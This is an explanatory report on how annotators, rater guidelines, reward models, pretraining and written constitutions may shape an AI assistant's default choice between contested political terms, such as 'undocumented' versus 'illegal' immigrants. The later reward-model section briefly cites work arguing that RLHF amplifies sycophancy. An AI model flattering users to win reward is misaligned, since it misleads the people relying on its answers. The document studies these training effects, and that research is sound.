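Annotators could easily give a high rating to an otherwise balanced answer that uses one side's nouns throughout. The annotator instructions that developers have published or reporters have obtained deal with balance, tone and harm much more than with nouns. Where the instructions don't cover a word, annotators have to rely on their own taste.

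A researcher could separate the effect of the instructions from that of the annotators' own word preferences by varying the instructions and the annotators one at a time. Nobody seems to have published such a test for contested terms. The available evidence consists of the instructions, some facts about the annotators, and experiments on words with no political meaning, such as "delve".

### InstructGPT's annotators

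The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, some months before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers for fine-tuning and ranked four to nine answers per prompt for preference training.

OpenAI screened candidate annotators by checking how often they agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive. It defined sensitive text as text likely to provoke strong negative feelings, which could include political text. It also compared their rankings of answers with the researchers' rankings, graded the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and a grade of 6 out of 7. This kind of screening favors people who share the researchers' sense of what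 is offensive. If the researchers considered "illegal immigrant" offensive, the screening would have favored candidates who agreed, though there is no evidence that the test included the phrase.

Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. About three quarters of respondents were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. The survey didn't ask about politics, and nationality is a poor guide to which words an annotator prefers for contested subjects. An annotator in Dhaka might regard "illegal immigrant" as ordinary English, or might have learned "undocumented" from American news.

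OpenAI asked the contractors to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpfulness came first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first in the final evaluation of the model. The published excerpt of the instructions comes from the final evaluation, so it is only an approximate guide to what the contractors read during training. The excerpt names no contested term and has no section on politics.

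Some of OpenAI's general rules could still affect how annotators judge political nouns. Under harmlessness, OpenAI warned against "using biased language against a particular group". An annotator who considers "illegal immigrants" biased can apply that rule directly. One who considers "undocumented immigrants" a euphemism has to rely on truthfulness or the request for clear language, which don't fit as well.

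Suppose that 20 of 100 annotators object to "illegal" and another 20 object to "undocumented". Suppose also that everyone who objects to "illegal" applies the rule on biased language, but only 10 of those who object to "undocumented" find a rule that fits. If the other 70 annotators choose at random, the answer with "undocumented" gets 20 + 35 = 55 of the 100 votes on average, even though equal numbers of annotators object to each word.

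OpenAI suggested that annotators decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. That probably favors the cautious wording of a company help desk, which may avoid both sides' terms for a contested subject.

Few of the ratings can have concerned immigration. For some of the training prompts, contractors recorded whether the content was sensitive, a category that includes sex and violence as well as politics. Of these, they marked as sensitive 6.9% of the prompts used for rankings and 0.9% of those with written example answers. Most of what InstructGPT learned about tone must therefore have come from ratings on other subjects.

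### Instructions on "culture war" subjects

OpenAI gave ChatGPT's reviewers more explicit guidance on politics. In February 2023 it published part of this guidance as *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*. According to Kopytoff's *‘I can’t answer that’* (2023), the document dates from July 2022, and OpenAI updated it that December, shortly after ChatGPT's launch. The document's section on "culture war" topics lists abortion, homosexuality, transgender rights and "cultural conflicts based on values, morality, and lifestyle".

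The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reprints the advice. On controversial topics, the assistant should offer to describe the viewpoints of people and movements, and should break politically loaded questions into simpler informational ones where possible. If a user asks for an argument for one side, it should generally write one unless the argument is inflammatory or dangerous. It should not affiliate with a side or judge a group as good or bad.

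These rules leave the choice of terms open. A reviewer applying the rule against taking sides could reject both "undocumented" and "illegal", while one thinking mainly of the rule against judging groups would object more strongly to "illegal". Describing a movement's viewpoint also requires naming the movement, and the published rules don't settle whether to call opponents of abortion "pro-life" or "anti-abortion".

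Semafor's *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* reports that conservative critics alleged at the time that OpenAI employees had deliberately installed refusals for some political prompts and that the chatbot's answers were programmed to skew left. The published rules are evidence against a written policy of favoring the left, especially as OpenAI also told reviewers not to favor any political group. OpenAI called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features".

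OpenAI may also have given reviewers guidance on particular words that the public never saw, since it released only a portion of its guidelines and met the reviewers weekly to answer questions. It has since moved some such guidance into its public Model Spec, which it intended as guidelines for researchers and data labelers, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Reveals Internal Rules for ChatGPT* (2024).

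Open projects have published simpler instructions. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a crowdsourced dataset whose contributors wrote and rated chatbot answers. When a user asked for an opinion, contributors had to include at least two common viewpoints without presenting them as the assistant's own. They also had to stay polite to rude users. An answer could use either name for immigrants and still meet all these requirements.

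*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) adapted part of InstructGPT's guidance for an open project. Annotators compared two answers on a scale from 1 to 8 and favored whichever they "personally find more useful". The instructions contain nothing about politics or terminology. An annotator who finds "illegal immigrants" grating, or "undocumented immigrants" evasive, would be following the instructions by marking down an answer that uses the term.

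### Instructions at xAI and Apple

Some later instructions were more openly political. In February 2025, Business Insider reported on documents that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used to train the "AI tutors" who rate answers from its chatbot Grok. Snoswell writes in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that xAI told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was not supposed to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but it was also not supposed to claim that both sides had merit when they did not. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that reviewers had to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

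Neither account mentions a rule about particular terms. Still, a word is easier to spot than a slanted argument, so a tutor looking for "woke ideology" might treat "undocumented immigrants" as a sign of it. The instruction would then shift word choice in the opposite direction from InstructGPT's rule on biased language. Both accounts are brief and second-hand, and the full documents could contain a list of words to avoid.

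Apple's instructions come closest to a rule about political vocabulary. Politico obtained two versions that annotators used for Apple's AI models, one from 2024 and one from March 2025. About 200 people did this work in Barcelona for the contractor Transperfect, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*.

Both versions of Apple's annotator instructions included the example prompt "Hey, can you tell me why Trump supporters are so radical?" The earlier version treated it as possible discrimination based on political affiliation. MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* (2025) reports that in the later version, Apple told annotators that the word "radical" should be "thoroughly scrutinized" because it could seem "inflammatory or judgmental" and could stereotype a whole group. Apple had also removed passages on "intolerance"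 and "systemic racism".

An annotator could apply the same reasoning to "illegal immigrants", which also attaches a judgmental adjective to a whole group, although "radical" isn't half of a contested term pair and appears in the user's question in this example. The instruction would then count against the term conservatives prefer in a question about immigration, even though it protects a conservative group in the example.

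Apple also added Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to its list of sensitive topics, which already covered disputed territories in general. Marking a place as sensitive warns annotators to be careful but doesn't specify which name to accept. Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach "completely false", and Transperfect issued a similar denial. 9to5Mac points out that Apple didn't deny the specific changes.

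Even a rule with no political purpose can affect the choice between contested names. Search Engine Land describes leaked guidelines in which Apple told raters to check that an answer matched the user's locale, including its cultural and regional context. A rater could reasonably use that rule to reward "Gulf of America" in answers to Americans and "Gulf of Mexico" in answers to everyone else.

### Where "delve" came from

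The best evidence that annotators' tastes can change a model's vocabulary concerns uncontested words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason such as a new virus. Juzek and Ward also had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and compared its vocabulary with that of the originals. Twenty-one words had both spiked in PubMed and appeared more often in ChatGPT's versions. One of them, "delves", rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

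Juzek and Ward found that ChatGPT used the 21 words far more often than they appear in Wikipedia, news text or scientific abstracts, so simple copying from pretraining text was an unlikely explanation. They also checked collections of English from different countries and found no sign that the words were especially common in any of them. This is evidence against a popular theory that annotators in countries such as Nigeria had passed on their own variety of English, though most of the collections contain only about a million words.

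A comparison of two versions of Llama 2 suggested that tuning was the cause. ChatGPT's abstracts were about 1% more surprising than the human ones to the base model, but about 16% less surprising to the tuned model. But the abstracts differed in more than these 21 words, and tuning includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

To test annotators' taste directly, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts of the same paper, one with several of the words and one without. After they removed careless answers, 607 relevant ratings remained. Raters slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant.

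The result depended on whether "delve" appeared in the first sentence. When it did, raters chose the abstract without the overused words about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the abstract with the overused words about 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample this size. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with chatbots. They also concede that forcing ChatGPT to include certain words may have made those abstracts worse.

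### A second experiment with raters

The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), started with models instead of a database. It had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B each continue 9,853 half-finished PubMed abstracts from 2020, then compared how often each word appeared in their output.

| Word | Base model (per million words) | Tuned model (per million words) |
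|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

Of 32 words that earlier research had linked to chatbots, 28 were more common in the tuned model than in the base model. The sizes of the increases are less reliable, because in a corpus this small a rate of 0.6 per million means the base model used the word about once. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the original abstracts were about radar, and only the tuned model kept writing about the subject.

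Next, the researchers gave each word a score:

score = (tuned rate − base rate) / base rate × 100 / 1000

A word's score is its percentage increase divided by 1,000, so "underscore" scores about 2.8. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. To avoid forcing words into a text, they had the tuned Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and discarded any that contained one of the 21 notorious words. They then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract and selected the 30 pairs with the largest gaps. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring versions 1.7, and their lengths were nearly the same.

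Researchers recruited 400 raters from English-speaking countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire annotators. Nine in ten raters were from Africa. They excluded almost half of the raters, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. The remaining raters preferred the high-scoring text 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and there were only 30 pairs in total. They also ran an analysis that allowed for differences between raters and between pairs, but they tested whether the average differed from zero rather than from 50%, the relevant comparison. The figures from that analysis imply that the true preference could be between 49.3% and 55.5%. The experiment suggests a preference, but the evidence is weaker than the headline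 result implies.

"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, is an exception. Its score of 8.3 is higher than the average high-scoring text's total. But in pairs where the high-scoring text contained it, raters chose that text only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers suggest that the word stood out and put people off, as "delve" may have done. If real annotators reacted the same way, their ratings can't explain why the tuned model uses "nuanced" so much. Another possible source is the example answers used in Llama's supervised fine-tuning, although Juzek and Ward argue that this stage isn't known to cause overuse.

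Excluding annotators who failed attention checks or minimum reading times may have hidden part of the effect. One proposed explanation for the effect is that hurried annotators treat certain words as a sign of quality instead of reading closely, and the checks remove those annotators.

A preference too small for most annotators to notice can still matter, because training amplifies it. Suppose that 52.4% is the true figure, and that developers set rewards so that the difference in reward between two texts equals the log-odds of an annotator choosing one over the other. That difference is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.10. The idealized formula for preference training divides it by the penalty strength β. If β is 0.1, the log-odds of the model producing the preferred text rather than the other rise by about 0.96, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.6.

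### From "delve" to "undocumented"

These experiments make it plausible that annotators could give a model a default political noun without anyone intending it. They don't show which noun that would be, and political words differ from "underscore" in important ways.

Most of the overused words influence raters without being noticed. Americans, at least, notice "illegal immigrant" immediately, so it may be more like "delve", where noticing the word seems to have reversed the preference. A contested term could therefore have an effect much larger than two or three percentage points, in either direction depending on who is rating. If annotators hold opposite views, their ratings could cancel out and average near 50% despite their strong opinions.

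Annotators who don't follow American politics might react less strongly. Some might also prefer "illegal" because it is easier to understand. Rossell Hayes suggested that even some Americans don't know the word "undocumented" well. Where annotators live could therefore matter, but the two studies of "delve" can't show how, since neither compared raters from different regions or included a political text.

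Contested terms are in one respect easier to study than words like "nuanced". A tuned model may write "nuanced" more often because it discusses nuance more, in which case the change is partly in subject. But "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal immigrants" refer to roughly the same people, so a change in their ratio is more clearly a change in wording.

### Preferences hidden in rating datasets

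Researchers can also look for annotators' preferences in ratings developers have already collected. *From Weights to Words* (2026) cites one such project, *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), which aims to learn human-readable descriptions of preference data. For contested terms, a useful description would be, for example, "annotators prefer answers that say 'undocumented'", with an estimate of how strong that preference is.

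Annotators' word preferences are hard to infer from the answers they choose, because answers rarely differ only in a single term. In an invented dataset, 200 pairs of answers about immigration have "undocumented" on one side and "illegal" on the other. The answer with "undocumented" is more polite in 140 pairs, and the answer with "illegal" is more polite in the other 60. Annotators choose the more polite answer 65% of the time, whichever word it uses. The answer with "undocumented" therefore wins 140 × 0.65 + 60 × 0.35 = 112 times, or 56%.

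A researcher can separate the two influences with a regression:

log-odds of choosing A over B = a × (politeness of A − politeness of B) + b × (noun in A − noun in B)

Here "noun" is 1 for "undocumented" and 0 for "illegal", and politeness is 1 for the more polite answer and 0 for the other. In the invented data, a is 0.62 and b is zero, which is correct because the annotators have no preference between the nouns. Preference training doesn't necessarily separate the effect of the noun from that of politeness. A noun is easier to detect than politeness, so even when the instructions mention only tone, the model may learn to use "undocumented" as part of being polite.

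A preference for caution can also change a model's word choice. If annotators prefer answers that acknowledge disagreement, and those answers more often say "people without legal status", training would make that phrase more common. The effect depends on which words already tend to appear in the more cautious or respectful answers among those annotators compare, and therefore on the model that wrote the answers.

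Datasets differ in how strongly their annotators favor polite answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares MultiPref, which combines votes from experts and non-experts, PRISM, which focuses on questions about values, and a public "arena" where chatbot users vote between answers. Raters in MultiPref and PRISM favored more polite answers, but arena voters did not appear to. Arena voters also showed little preference for answers that were less harmful or included ethical considerations. If politeness tends to bring "undocumented" with it, training on arena votes should favor that word less than training on PRISM would. This prediction is untested, because the comparison covers tone and style rather than political terms.

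PRISM is a promising dataset for testing this, because its raters are diverse and often discussed contested subjects. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes how 1,500 people across 75 countries wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They also wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave, so a researcher could check whether people who asked for neutrality gave lower ratings to answers that used either noun.

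The qualities people ask for in general may differ from those that guide their ratings. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counts keywords in the reasons annotators gave for their choices in HelpSteer2, a public Nvidia dataset, and in PRISM participants' survey answers.

| Theme | HelpSteer2 reasons | PRISM survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
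| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

HelpSteer2's annotators hardly ever mentioned fairness. This must be partly because ordinary prompts seldom raise it, and a keyword count would miss preferences that annotators didn't put into words. Still, the figures suggest that a dataset like this contains few deliberate judgments about political wording. Any effect on a model's nouns would come mainly from habits and associations with tone.

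Some annotators may have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the question. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training.) In two datasets, they found that inconsistent ratings leaned in a particular direction rather than cancelling out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful. If an annotator has no opinion on "undocumented", the wording of the instructions could serve as the cue. A reminder about biased language just before the task might create the preference that the developer then records as the annotator's own.

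An experiment could measure the influence of both the instructions and the annotators' own word preferences. Researchers would take real answers about immigration and make two copies of each that differ only in the contested noun. Annotators in several countries would choose between the copies after reading one of three instructions: InstructGPT's rule on biased language, Lambert's request to choose whatever they find more useful, or a rule against "woke ideology". Unrelated pairs would help hide the purpose. Detecting a preference of 52.4% would take about 3,400 independent ratings under each set of instructions, but detecting a preference of 60% would take about 200.

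## How reward models mix pretraining with human ratings

Annotators could be evenly split between "undocumented" and "illegal", and a reward model trained on their ratings could still favor one of the words. Developers don't build a reward model from nothing. They take a language model that has already been through pretraining, and usually some tuning, and turn it into a scorer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI replaced the layer of a GPT-3 model that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes much the same design as the most common one. An answer's score is

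r = w · h + c

where h is the list of activations at the answer's last token, w is a set of weights and c is a constant. Only w and c are new. The activations come from the language model, and training on ratings adjusts them, usually in a single pass through the data.

Ratings can affect a political term that no annotator judged. Suppose none of the rated answers mentions immigration, but annotators prefer formal prose. If the language model's activations for "undocumented immigrants" resemble those for formal prose, the reward model will score the term higher. With a language model that has different associations, the same ratings could produce a preference for "illegal immigrants". Such indirect effects are probably common, because few ratings concern immigration.

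### How a reward changes the odds

For one prompt, the ideal result of preference training is the set of probabilities p(y) for answers y that maximizes the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the earlier probabilities:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p₀(y)]

Here p₀(y) is an answer's probability before this stage, and β again sets the strength of the penalty. *EXACT* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so r(y) − β ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] must be the same for every answer. Solving for p(y) gives

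p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers in control theory had also derived it before those working on language models largely rediscovered it.

For two answers, a and b, that differ only in the noun, Z cancels:

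p(a)/p(b) = [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

The reward multiplies the odds by the exponential of the scaled reward difference. Taking logarithms gives the additive rule used earlier to compare the stages of training.

In a hypothetical case, the odds of "undocumented" against "illegal" start at 1 to 2 and the scaled difference is 1.1. Since e^1.1 is about 3, the odds become about 3 to 2, and the share of "undocumented" rises from 33% to 60%. If β is 0.1, this requires a reward difference of only 0.11. Annotators would produce that difference by choosing the answer with "undocumented" 52.7% of the time. But if they were evenly split and the reward model had kept the same difference from its pretraining, the default would change by the same amount.

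### Scoring the whole vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined reward models' preferences without generating any answers. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which was about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Two reward models from the same developer gave noticeably different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked variants of "love" near the top, while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first.

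Two other results could matter for political nouns. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and in some models this held even after the team controlled for how positive the words were. The team suggests that the effect of word frequency may carry over from pretraining. If so, it would favor "illegal" over "undocumented", which is much less common in English. The team also found words for minorities, such as "homosexuals", near the bottom of some rankings, probably because such words appear disproportionately in answers that annotators rejected. If both names for immigrants appear mainly in hostile answers, a reward model could give both low scores, which would push the assistant toward using neither.

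In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the underlying language model explains such differences. They studied ten leading reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computation, they scored a list of nouns from a psychologists' dictionary instead of the whole vocabulary. "Agency" words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern a person's own goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

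Agency words ranked higher as answers to the positive questions in the Llama-based models, and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, which suggests that it reflects what the words mean and not just how familiar they are. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Across the full vocabularies, the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. In the Llama-based models, they included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so even those models favored communion words like "love" over agency words like "freedom" by this measure.

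In a second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, words about authority and fairness ranked higher in the Llama-based models on the positive questions, while words about care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. Psychologists usually associate care and fairness with American liberals, and authority, loyalty and sanctity more with conservatives, so the words that ranked higher in each family were a mix of the two.

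### Finding the same preference before the ratings

The ten reward models come from several developers, who didn't all use the same ratings, so Christian and colleagues looked for the pattern in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns that appear in both vocabularies. Both the tuned and pretrained versions showed the same split between agency and communion, so the split existed before anyone trained a reward model.

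They also compared whole vocabularies by using the reweighting formula in reverse. If one language model gives a token probability p and another gives it probability q, the reward that would turn the first model into the second is ln q − ln p, apart from its scale and a constant.

The raw difference gives a poor ranking because most tokens are ones that neither model would ever use as the answer, and the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. The *mixture-weighted log-ratio* solves this by multiplying the difference by the token's average probability in the two models:

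½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

With invented probabilities, the weighting has this effect:

| Token | p | q | Raw difference | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| A fragment of computer code | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.2 | 0.00000005 |

The raw difference puts the code fragment far above "Freedom", but after weighting it hardly counts.

To check the measure, the team tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition", then tried to recover those words by comparing the copy with the original. The weighted measure and one other did best out of eight, and the team preferred the weighted one because swapping the two models exactly reverses its ranking.

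Of the 85,517 tokens compared between the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" most favored Llama. "Love" most favored Gemma, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

This measure could help with contested terms because it doesn't require a list of pairs. A researcher could compare a base model with its tuned version after the words "thousands of" and see whether political nouns are among the tokens that changed most. Words that span several tokens would again be a problem, since the third-highest token in the comparison of Llama and Gemma was the fragment "Un".

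### The same ratings on different language models

For a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same settings and ratings for both. The ratings came from Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, and from samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

With the Skywork ratings, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first third of training. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families". The rankings then stabilized, but a gap remained. Its size depended little on the source of the ratings and more on how many there were, and closing it seemed to take roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

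In some cases, differences between reward models persisted even after extensive training. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favored communion words even more than the Gemma-based one did, and it still differed from the Llama-based one after training on 106,000 comparisons. Another developer's Gemma-based and Llama-based models differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That developer's training method preserves the language model's ability to generate text, and may also preserve its preferences.

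These experiments are good evidence that reward models can inherit preferences, but the trained models were small, with 2 or 3 billion parameters. The training also adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and full training might erase more of the inherited preferences. The answers were single words, although the earlier study by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers. Above all, "freedom" and "love" are not rival names for the same thing, so the tests don't show whether a preference for "undocumented" over "illegal" would be equally durable.

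*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found the opposite pattern. The researchers added short prefixes that identified an answer's writer by gender or race. Before training on the ratings, the language models had different preferences. Flan-T5-Large, for instance, strongly favored "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on the same Reddit ratings, the reward models consistently favored the prefixes for women and for Black writers. The study concludes that the bias came mostly from the ratings, though each dataset had only around 10,000 examples.

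Both results could be right if the effect of ratings depends on how much information they contain about a particular feature. The Reddit data may have contained a strong signal about how writers describe themselves, while ordinary ratings seldom bear on "love" and "freedom". For a contested term, the total number of comparisons would then matter less than the number that involve the term or something closely associated with it, which might be only a few dozen in a set of 100,000.

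*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that any systematic tilt in a reward reflects the feedback. But its analysis concerns an ideal reward, without errors from limited data or model capacity. With unlimited comparisons of the two nouns, the annotators' views would determine which one the reward favors. Real datasets fall far short of that, so pretraining can also influence the reward.

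### Political lean in reward models

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for political stance in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three open reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, but the lean varied by topic. The paper's regression for these three models implies a left lean of about 0.35 reward points on immigration and a right lean of about 0.13 on taxes.

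Ratings by left-leaning annotators could explain that result, so the team also trained reward models on data meant to contain only truths and falsehoods, such as science questions. They used three sizes of Pythia and four datasets, and removed the little political content they found. Eleven of the twelve combinations still leaned left. Differences in style between true and false statements seemed to explain the lean for only one dataset, and the team did not settle where the lean came from.

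Christian and colleagues cite this open question and identify pretraining as a source of bias in reward models, but they didn't test political statements. Pretraining is a plausible explanation for the Pythia results, since Pythia's corpus leaned furthest left of the pretraining sets that Ceron and colleagues studied. But the truth experiment used only Pythia models. Repeating the experiment with language models trained on different corpora would show whether the lean depends on the corpus.

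*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) complicates the finding that reward models generally lean left. It compared seven reward models with the answers of 60 groups in American opinion surveys, and the models best matched Southerners with less formal education. Two of the seven models were also in Fulay and colleagues' study, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The method may explain some of it. Elle converted the scores for each question's answer options into probabilities, and a model that scored the options nearly equally would best match groups whose opinions are evenly spread. Consistent with this, groups with more extreme ideologies matched worse.

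Neither study isolates the effect of nouns. A left-leaning statement about immigration might score higher for its position, its tone or its use of "undocumented". Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, use a design that would separate these effects. They score sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "they", and count how often one version scores higher. They convert that share into log-odds because reward models use different scales. The same could be done with "undocumented" and "illegal" in otherwise identical answers. If "undocumented" scored higher in 180 of 240 pairs, the log-odds would be 1.1. But this figure measures how consistently a reward model scores a word higher, not by how much, so it can't go directly into the reweighting formula. A single test might also mislead, since one of their models did best on one measure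 of gender bias and worst on another.

### Two ways for pretraining to affect the default

Pretraining sets the odds with which an assistant enters preference training, and it can also influence the reward that multiplies those odds. Suppose that developers train the same assistant with two reward models. Both learned from the same ratings, but their underlying language models lean in opposite directions. All the invented figures below are log-odds of "undocumented" over "illegal":

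| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant before preference training | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Effect of the ratings | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Lean inherited by the reward model | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Assistant afterward | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The assistant favors "undocumented" by 3 to 2 with reward model A and "illegal" by 3 to 2 with reward model B, even though the annotators made the same choices for both. A stage-by-stage tally of the changes would attribute the whole shift to preference training in both cases. The table is also a simplification, because the underlying language model both adds its own lean and affects how the ratings generalize.

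The two effects can reinforce each other when a developer builds the assistant and the reward model from the same family, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models ranked text from their own language model's family slightly higher than other reward models did, regardless of which ratings they were trained on. An assistant might therefore receive slightly more reward for wording it already tends to use.

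Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on the assistant's side in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, a study of polite speech rather than politics. They tuned Qwen and Llama models on the same feedback and, in half of the runs, used the same reward model for both. The two families mostly continued to balance being informative and being kind differently, though on one measure the shared reward model made them converge.

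Even under DPO, if an AI judge supplies the ratings, its pretraining can influence them. *PoliticsBench* (2026) reports that its three AI judges strongly marked down a right-leaning answer, though it used them to evaluate models, not to train them. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the base model being tuned also supplies the preference rankings for its own reward model. The base model's pretraining therefore influences the ratings, the reward model and the assistant's starting point.

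Researchers could measure the two effects on a contested term by building an assistant and a reward model from each of two model families and training all four combinations on the same ratings. Comparing the two assistants under one reward model would show the effect of the starting point, and comparing the two reward models on one assistant would show the lean that the scoring inherits from pretraining.

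## Constitutions, model specifications and system prompts

A developer can train a model on written principles about word choice, or put instructions in the system prompt, instead of leaving word preferences to raters and reward models. Anthropic and OpenAI do both, and both have published guidance on political wording. But the guidance calls for neutral language without listing the neutral terms, so the specific terms a model uses must still come from another source.

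### From a written principle to the weights

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out the best-known method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). It works roughly like this:

1. A model answers a prompt.
2. The developer gives the model its own answer and a principle from the constitution, and the model writes a criticism of the answer.
3. The model rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat with other principles.
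4. The developer fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a model judges which one fits a principle better.
6. The developer trains a reward model on those judgments and uses it in preference training.

The principles in that work mostly concerned harm, not political vocabulary, but the procedure is the same for any principle. A principle affects the weights only through the rewritten answers and the judgments, so its effect on nouns depends on which nouns the model criticizes and what it replaces them with.

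Suppose the principle is "use neutral terms", and half of a model's answers use "undocumented" and half use "illegal". Suppose also that the model criticizes 60% of the answers with "illegal" and 20% of those with "undocumented". When it criticizes "illegal", it switches to "undocumented" half the time and to a description such as "people without legal status" the other half. When it criticizes "undocumented", it always switches to the description.

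| Rounds of rewriting | "undocumented" | "illegal" | Description | Log-odds of "undocumented" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 55 | 20 | 25 | 1.0 |
| Two | 50 | 8 | 42 | 1.8 |

The principle works in that 42 of 100 answers now avoid both names, but in the other 58 the ratio of one name to the other has gone from even to about 6 to 1. The 60% and the 20% come from whatever the model learned in pretraining and earlier tuning about which words people object to, not from the principle.

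The judging in step 5 has the same weakness, since an AI judge's pretraining can influence its rankings.

Anthropic has also used shorter texts in training. According to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), its models since early 2024 have gone through "character training", in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that are closer to a set of written traits. One trait reads in part, "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible". This method also requires a judgment about which of two answers is closer to the trait.

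OpenAI first intended its specification as guidelines for data labelers. When it released the first draft, the *Model Spec* (2024), in May 2024, it had not yet used it that way, though it had based parts of it on earlier labeling documents. It was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instead consists of direct instructions to the model, apart from an overview and some commentary. The same kind of sentence about wording could therefore have influenced a default first through labelers' understanding of it and later through a model's.

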